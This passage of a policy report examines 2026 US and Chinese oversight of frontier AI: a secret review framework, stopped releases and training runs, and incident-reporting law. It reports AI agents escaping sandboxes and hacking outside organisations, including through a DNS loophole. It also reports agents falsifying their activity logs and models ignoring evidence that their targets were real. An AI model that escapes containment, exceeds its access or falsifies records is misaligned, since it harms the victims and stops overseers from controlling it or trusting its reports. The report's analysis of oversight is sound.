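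Even the companies that attended don't fully know the final rules. They had commented on a draft, but the White House didn't let them scan or photograph the finished document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). In September, sources still had questions about how to approach the government, who would review the models and which models counted. One joked that officials had more or less left companies to recognize a new frontier model themselves.

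Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies attended the discussions. Smaller laboratories worry that the rules will entrench the largest ones. This is a common route to regulatory capture, because the companies with the most at stake help draft rules that their competitors can't read.

### What the public stopped learning

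In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The claim comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarized by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties have since raised concerns. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on June 26 and urged them to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He was responding to the press reports, so his letter doesn't independently confirm the pause. In an August letter, Khanna, a Democrat, complained about a narrower change, that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

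The framework's secrecy is much better documented. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the White House didn't intend to release the framework, and CBS News found it still unpublished on September 10. By then, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had asked the president to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they praised the administration's efforts on AI safety and argued that the framework must be public.

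Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal documents. It sued four agencies for them on September 1. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out so much that Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little beyond the names of two people involved.

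On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found for the four agencies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the documents:

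| Withheld records | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, cybersecurity information-sharing law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, cybersecurity information-sharing law, confidential business information |

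Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these reasons by early November. The lawsuit established that the framework is seven pages long.

### The case for secrecy

The government has a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains that an adversary who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can detect. If the tests were public, a developer could also train a model to pass them without making it any safer.

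The government also has a reasonable case for withholding the list of trusted partners. It told Protect Democracy that it had drawn the names from companies' confidential customer lists. If it published them, thieves would learn which banks or utilities had early access to a powerful hacking tool. Officials can also expect some privacy when they ask for legal advice on a draft order, because without it they may stop asking in writing.

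The argument for secrecy is weaker for the framework. It reportedly covers which models qualify, how long a review lasts and who may use a model in the meantime, and publishing most of that wouldn't reveal any test questions. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classified only the benchmark. It also quotes a White House official who told Axios in August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government's later national security claim is hard to reconcile with that remark, unless officials classified the framework afterward or only part of it is sensitive. However, the order doesn't require anyone to publish the framework.

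Secrecy also hinders people who could make AI safer. Protect Democracy points to California legislators who were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and to independent evaluators who study the same dangers. Developers outside the meetings can't prepare for requirements they haven't read. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the secret criteria also won't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards, so outsiders can't point out mistakes.

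China controls model launches much more tightly than the United States does, yet it publishes the pass marks for its safety tests. The comparison has limits because tests of political content are less sensitive than tests of hacking, but it shows that state involvement doesn't require secret rules. The American changes are fair evidence that a government can take a larger part in testing while the public learns less. They don't show that the government's larger role caused the public to learn less, because the same White House chose both. What officials gained is also harder to document than what the public lost, because the old agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic already gave government testers models before release, and nobody outside the government can tell how much more the NSA has learned.

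### One agency sets the standard and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert can currently catch an error, although some people with security clearances could check the agency's work without making it public. The government also has not set criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can tell whether it chose them for good reasons.

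Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models as a third party. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish the qualifications for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. Liu considers the extra time and money needed for the assessment manageable because the centers already work under government contracts.

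This would probably catch technical mistakes. It seems less likely to protect against political pressure, since the centers depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Liu counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but those relationships could also make the centers reluctant to contradict an important customer. The Pentagon has faced a similar problem with weapons and partly addresses it by keeping some testing separate from the offices that buy them.

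The NSA may also have mixed motives. A model that is very good at hacking is a danger to American networks and a useful tool for an agency that spies on foreign ones. Three days after signing the order, President Trump instructed security agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA doesn't build these models, so it is more independent than a company testing its own product. But it belongs to a government that wants to use them, so it might find it inconvenient to recommend a long delay.

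Testers from another country could provide some of the missing scrutiny. In September, however, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers until the American review was over. This would leave the British less time to test a model before its public release. If the American review took up all the available time, the NSA's judgment would be the only government judgment of the model when it came out.

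### How little the records show about the tests

The official documents describe who tests the models and when, but not how well. When the administration announced that its tests were ready, a White House official didn't immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The public doesn't know how many models the NSA has tested, whether any did badly, or whether a developer changed a model because of the results.

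The 28 withheld messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing trusted partners for at least one covered model about five weeks before they finished the framework. This is limited evidence of testing, because several messages could concern the same model, and a message that names approved partners doesn't prove that anyone tested the model thoroughly first.

Resources are another reason for doubt. The Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to develop the benchmark. The NSA has its own expertise and may not need much help, but a weak partner agency would have trouble challenging the NSA's conclusions.

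Press reports can't settle the matter either, because most rely on unnamed people describing meetings about procedure, and some of those people work for companies with a commercial interest in the rules. Even an excellent benchmark would leave a large gap, because the order defines covered models by their hacking abilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never qualify for review.

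## Cases in which an AI release or training run was stopped

Officials publish little about their tests, so the stops that became public are better evidence of who can halt a dangerous model. In 2026 the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped or restricted at least one frontier model. In China, regulators have acted against thousands of AI products, and competing chatbots have switched off the same feature during a national exam. The cases differ in who decided, on what authority, and whether the stop affected training, a release or a service already in use.

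### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*).

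The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and know-how to foreigners, even inside the United States. These laws let a government act within days, but they suited this problem poorly because the order didn't forbid an American to use Fable 5 for a cyberattack. Americans lost access only because of how Anthropic ran its service, and a company that checked its customers' citizenship could have kept selling to them.

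Accounts conflict over what prompted the order. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Testers at the British government's AI institute had announced on June 9 that they had jailbroken Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days of work, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Wheatley reports that The Wall Street Journal traced the order to Amazon. Amazon's researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that could help a cyberattack, and its chief executive telephoned the Treasury secretary. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic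 disputed this.

These accounts could all be partly true. If Sacks is right, the government used its legal powers only after a request had failed, which suggests that requests work better when officials have such powers to fall back on. If the Journal is right, the warning came from another company, Amazon, as people who favor several competing developers would expect. But Amazon invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, so its motives may have been mixed. Outsiders have seen no official finding that explains how dangerous the models were.

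The restriction was temporary, but Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that by August it had helped persuade the British government to study what would happen if Britain lost access to American models. One worry was that British companies would be more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. A stop that protects the country ordering it can therefore make its allies less safe.

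### Requests to OpenAI and lists of approved customers

Twelve days after the export order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The article describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

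OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but refusing would have looked risky because the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor to shut down two models. The government's later list of withheld records fits Altman's account, since the messages it lists to AI companies about trusted partners begin on June 25, the day after he spoke to staff.

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report, which relied on two unnamed people. They said that the companies had previously drawn up their own partner lists but now needed government approval for them. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, and the June executive order rules out a mandatory license.

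The two sides may be describing the same arrangement, since a company can be legally free to ignore officials and still expect trouble if it does. The withheld messages support the claim that officials reviewed partners, but they don't show that anyone rejected a partner or held back a model that a company wanted to release. The July reports are therefore fairly good evidence that officials influenced access, but weak evidence that they could stop a release.

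### Pauses that companies chose

Anthropic created one of those partner lists itself in April 2026, when it restricted Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to organizations it selected through an initiative called Project Glasswing. No law required this. Within about three months, the White House was reportedly approving the list, so Anthropic's precaution had given the government a convenient way to intervene.

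OpenAI's pauses went further because they affected training. On July 20, 2026, the company discovered that hundreds of its AI agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had broken out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. When it disclosed the pause on August 18, some of its largest training runs were still on hold, according to Kahn.

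The improvements that followed soon failed. On September 20, an agent in training was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found that it could still reach a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into the numerical ones computers use, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot.

OpenAI stopped that training run. It later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system again to look for others. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety lead, who wrote that these models would stay off "until we have hardened our systems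 further".

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in the first stop, monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and although monitoring caught it, detection was of limited use without a working shutdown.

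OpenAI later described a central control system that can block a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Frontier research jobs are also supposed to stop if the system breaks down. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) took these details from a risk report that OpenAI published in November. The 35 seconds begin with the command, so an undetected breach could still last for hours.

Most accounts say the September pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident on September 20 to the restart on October 1. OpenAI announced the wider pause in a September 25 report and described it as a later decision than stopping the first run. Most of its frontier training may therefore have stopped for less than 11 days. In October the company confirmed that training and internal use had resumed with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier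 AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

### Anthropic's delay before training

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, which is how well a model's behavior matches human intentions. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was not responding to a particular incident.

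Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier Claude model until January. Nobody outside the company ordered the delay, and it did not affect the Claude models already on sale. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects that included alignment. The reassignment is a better sign of a change in priorities than the delay alone, because a company can postpone a training run while the same people continue to prepare for it.

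Amodei described two other stops in the same essay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, weren't good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both passages but conflates the three decisions, and describes the six-week delay as a pause in releasing a model, although the model affected did not exist yet.

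The limit on internal use is unusual and probably the most useful of the three, because China's filing system and American pre-release tests largely miss that stage. Amodei gave no dates for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how long it lasted. They also can't tell how many employees still had access.

A six-week delay may also slow dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate a median slowdown of only two to three days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and the forecast depends on many uncertain assumptions, but it shows why the length of a pause is a poor measure of its effect.

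Lifland was more impressed by another of Anthropic's measures. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before using it to help develop more capable ones. A short delay repeated with every model can matter more than a longer one-time delay. Lifland estimates that if a developer did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

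### Chinese stops

The CAC's 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in its first stage, which shows that the agency can act on a very large scale. The total is a poor measure of the danger from frontier models, because a small application with no filing would count the same as a powerful model with dangerous capabilities.

A smaller case better shows how quickly competing Chinese companies can act together. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, several leading chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs, a feature students could have used to cheat. Bloomberg reported that they included Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi. Some told users that the feature was unavailable to keep the exam fair.

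No published order explains why the companies acted at the same time. Officials may have told them to, or each company may have known what officials would want. Either way, the stop avoided the main problem in the race model, in which a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. None of these companies could win the others' customers by leaving the feature on. American developers have not coordinated a stop like this.

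The exam pause was an easy case, though, because the companies gave up one feature for a few days and everyone knew in advance when it would return. Halting the training of their best models for months would cost them far more, and the government might not want that.

The known reasons for stops in China are missing paperwork, forbidden content and cheating. No publicly known stop there concerned a frontier danger such as help with weapons, advanced hacking or loss of human control. The CAC doesn't publish the applications it delays, so officials may have held back a dangerous model privately. But the national standard for the filing doesn't require tests for these dangers, so the procedure gives officials little reason to look for them.

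### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided, and on what basis | What stopped | How fast | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exam, June 2025 | The companies; no published order | One feature of running services | In time for the exam | The exam period | Cheating |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic, by choice | General release | Before launch | At least until July | Hacking ability |
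| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department, under export controls | Running services | Three days after launch | Temporary | Security |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | White House offices, by request | Broad release | Before launch | A preview period | Cybersecurity |
| Partner lists, July 2026 | White House, reportedly; officially voluntary | Access for partners without approval | Before access | Continuing in July | Security |
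| OpenAI's first pause, July 2026 | OpenAI, by choice | Parts of training | Within days of the discovery | Two weeks, longer for some runs | Attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | OpenAI, by choice | One run, then all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Under three hours for the run, up to five days for the rest | 11 days from incident to restart | Unauthorized internet access |
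| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Anthropic, by choice | The start of pre-training | Before training | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| CAC campaign, 2026 | CAC, under binding rules | Running products | Varied | Varied | Missing filings and other violations |

Companies made every decision in the table that stopped or delayed training. The governments acted on releases and running services, where they had legal powers or could at least ask a company to act. If the greatest danger arises before release, as it did in both of OpenAI's incidents, neither government has yet shown that it can stop the danger.

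OpenAI also set the conditions for ending the September pause and judged for itself that it had met them, although its July improvements had failed within weeks. An outside body with the power to approve the restart might have reached the same decision, but it would have had less to lose by waiting.

Of these cases, only the Commerce Department's order clearly stopped a leading model against the developer's wishes. The order was fast and effective, but it depended on a law written for another purpose and on evidence the public hasn't seen, so it would be a poor example for routine oversight to follow.

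### Which stops become public

The table almost certainly leaves out many stops. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for about six months before ChatGPT came out. Developers also cancel training runs and postpone products for ordinary technical reasons, and they have no duty to announce these decisions.

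Companies are more likely to announce a stop that makes them look responsible. This may explain why American developers appear in the table so often. Chinese developers may pause just as often without announcing it. A count of known stops would therefore be biased toward the country whose companies disclose more of them.

The stated reasons also call for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing, but that circumstances sometimes compel its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. A developer short of computing power could present an unavoidable delay as a precaution. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so, and the transfer of more than 100 employees suggests that it did not.

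Anthropic may have had financial reasons both for and against announcing the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had gone public on November 19, after raising $81 billion. New shareholders might dislike a delay that helps competitors, which would make the decision more costly and therefore more convincing. But they might also value a reputation for safety, especially when many voters want stricter rules on AI.

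Governments can have hidden reasons too. An administration might restrict a model because the model is dangerous, to keep a useful tool from other countries, or because it dislikes the developer. The June order fits all three explanations. It cited security, it applied only to foreigners, and Sacks, who defended the White House's conduct, had long criticized Anthropic. Officials could make the security explanation more convincing by publishing a summary of the evidence that leaves out details that would help an attacker.

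### A state that can stop may want to continue

A government running a single project could stop all the work at once, but it may also be the party most determined to continue. Davidson and Hadshar pointed out that pausing a race with China would be politically difficult, and the government might also want the finished model for its own intelligence agencies and military.

Some American evidence supports this concern. In June 2026, the administration stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. The same month, President Trump told security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Sacks, a presidential adviser, opposes a federal approval agency partly because it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". The Chinese government was eager for its companies to catch up after ChatGPT appeared.

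The June order shows that such a government can still act. Despite the competition with China, the government forced Anthropic, one of the country's leading developers, to withdraw its newest models within days of launch. But Anthropic was a private company with little support in the administration. A harder test would be whether the government would stop a model it had paid for and wanted to use, and none of the cases in the table comes close to that.

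Private companies have a similar conflict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His company, Anthropic, would also lose revenue in a pause. Yet Anthropic delayed a model, so a strong wish to continue doesn't always prevent a stop.

A government can overrule a reckless AI company, but only a court, a legislature or an independent safety board can overrule a government that develops AI recklessly. Secrecy may keep all three from learning of the danger.

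A second decision-maker can make it more likely that a dangerous training run is stopped. Suppose a company would stop such a run 30 percent of the time and a regulator would stop it 50 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the run continues only when both fail to act, which happens 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent of the time, so the chance of a stop is 65 percent. If the regulator took over the project and nobody else could intervene, the chance would fall to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, and the advantage shrinks if both make the same mistakes, which a shared fear of China could easily cause.

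The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes having the option to stop, which it calls "building the brakes", from using that option. A single government project might be fully able to stop but refuse to do so. With competing companies, more people can decide to stop, but each company may worry that the others won't slow down. A regulator that can stop every developer and builds nothing itself avoids part of both problems.

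### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wants the US government to have that power over private developers, and has asked for more of it over the year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted officials to be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. The November essay extended the proposed power to training and use inside a company.

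The later proposal has five parts: risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a limit on using new models to build their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. For the limit on building successors, Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators, including the testing organization METR, employee-like access to its models.

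For the fifth part, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he preferred to block the training or use of models beyond certain levels of ability until safety caught up, because that would reward companies for solving the safety problem. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause was justified.

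Amodei would also require a clear administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His own company's experience in June is a good argument for one. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block training and releases, but doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. Partly for that reason, he prefers limits on computing power, since officials can count chips more easily than they can decide whether a model is safe.

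Kahn describes Sacks's opposing case, which predicts long queues of models waiting for approval and accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily follow. Amodei replies that Anthropic favors exemptions for smaller developers. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. These rules weaken the claim that China will accept no limits, although labeling burdens a developer much less than halting training.

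The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) expresses doubt that developers would join a pause institution that made them share data and give up competitive advantages. It also describes the growing ties between developers and national security agencies as potentially troubling. The first objection is stronger against voluntary schemes than against a law. The second applies to any agency that can stop a release or training run and also wants to use the models.

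OpenAI's leaders have taken a similar position. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed changing limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, along with shared safety standards, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A call for common limits from two leading competitors is harder to dismiss as one company's attempt to hurt the other, though both might still benefit at the expense of smaller rivals.

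### Three proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major measures that would give the government clearer power to stop dangerous models, but none had become law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place.

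Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, so the model would stay unreleased if officials did nothing. Under a law that only allowed officials to block a model, the release would go ahead unless they acted. An understaffed agency would therefore cause delays under the MONITOR Act and miss dangers under a law that only allowed blocking. The MONITOR Act comes closest to China's filing procedure, although it is aimed at advanced models rather than all public chatbots.

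Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Regulators could adapt to new dangers more easily, but developers would find it harder to predict what might get a model blocked. A company could also argue in court that officials had treated it unfairly, and the court would have few written standards for deciding the case.

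The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of the three proposals, this draft most directly addresses the period before release. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have learned of the September breach within hours, whereas an approval rule that applied only at release would not have affected a model still in training.

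Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Johnson notes that the Democratic leader in the House has called AI regulation a top priority for the party's new majority, but a bill would still have to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Until one passes, the US government's most forceful tool for stopping a frontier model is the export law it used in June.

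## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A government can't stop a dangerous model that it doesn't know about. It can learn about a problem from the developer itself, or from someone who works there and reports it without the developer's consent. Incident-reporting laws deal with the first kind of report and whistleblower laws with the second.

### What developers must report

California and China both adopted incident-reporting rules in September 2025. California wrote its rules for AI, while China's cover computer networks in general.

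California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

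- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

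Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights but hadn't yet used them to hurt anyone, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the theft.

SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally better than China's filing procedure, which largely misses them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. But the developer writes the summary, and the maximum penalty for each violation is $1 million, which is very little for a company that expects to earn billions from an early launch.

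China's incident-reporting measures took effect on November 1, 2025. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) says they cover every network operator in China, including foreign companies. That includes nearly anyone who provides a digital service, according to CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents*, so an AI developer would have to comply. Operators must report an incident once it reaches a set level of severity, for example when it exposes the personal information of more than one million people.

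| | California's SB 53 | China's incident measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Network operators |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | Usually the provincial CAC office |
| What counts | Four kinds of AI incident, three of which require actual harm | Cybersecurity incidents above a set size |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Four hours for most companies |

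Some Chinese operators have even less time to report incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour and government departments have two, according to DLA Piper (2025). A provincial CAC office must pass the more serious reports to the national CAC within an hour, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

California's ordinary deadline is 90 times as long as China's, but the two laws serve different purposes. Four hours is enough to warn officials about a data leak or a network failure, but rarely enough to find out why an AI system misbehaved. The operator sends a fuller report later. The Chinese measures rank incidents by the damage to networks, data and the economy, so an incident in which a model deceived its developer without causing much damage would probably not have to be reported.

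The laws also make different organizations responsible for reporting. If a Chinese company's model entered another company's network, the clearest duty to report would fall on the victim, which might not notice the intrusion. California puts the duty on the developer, which has the records of what its model did.

SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so Californians will learn little from them directly. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

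### The break-ins of 2026

The California law soon faced a test when OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Other companies then reported that their models had also entered real organizations' systems during evaluations.

| Developer | When it happened | Who made it public, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | June and July 2026 | OpenAI, July 21 |
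| OpenAI (a German website) | May 2026 | Reuters, September |
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April 2026 | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Anthropic (a fourth incident) | January 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| Meta | Unclear | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September |

CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's case involved three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

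SB 53 required none of the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Google's case probably didn't either, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or enormous losses from it.

The Hugging Face attack came closest to the fourth kind of incident. METR found in an independent report that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception, so the law's exception for tests designed to do so may not apply. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a developer that has to judge this about itself has an obvious reason to decide that it need not report.

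China's four-hour reporting deadline might not have helped. In the most serious incident Anthropic disclosed in July, the model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data, far below the Chinese threshold of one million people's personal information. Unless the incident met one of the other Chinese thresholds, neither place would have required a report.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that most of the delay in disclosing the incidents came before anyone noticed them. The company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It had found all three incidents by the next day, notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The earliest incident had happened in April, so evidence of it had been in the records for about three months before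 anyone looked. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't check its records has nothing to report. A lower reporting threshold, such as any unauthorized entry into a real outside system, would have covered the known cases. But they would have come to light sooner only if the law had also required companies to monitor their tests.

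Competition helped in this case, because one company's admission led a rival to examine its own records. Outside scrutiny also helped. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set its first search had missed, including the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

The September report also corrected the July one. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but its first account made the models' behavior look better than it was and would have misled a regulator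 that received only that report.

Both companies also set the terms of outside investigations. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behavior in May. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Anthropic gave METR broader access, including to employees, for an initial eight weeks. A regulator with legal powers wouldn't have to negotiate which period it could examine.

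The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, reported another case on August 4. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it had to admit a problem with its own test as well as with the model.

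The incidents changed some positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though he said this while running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right.

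Republican US senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats California's SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own precautions while officials check their claims. It also warns that the state still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The summer's events support that warning, since officials can't check a claim about an incident that nobody has to report.

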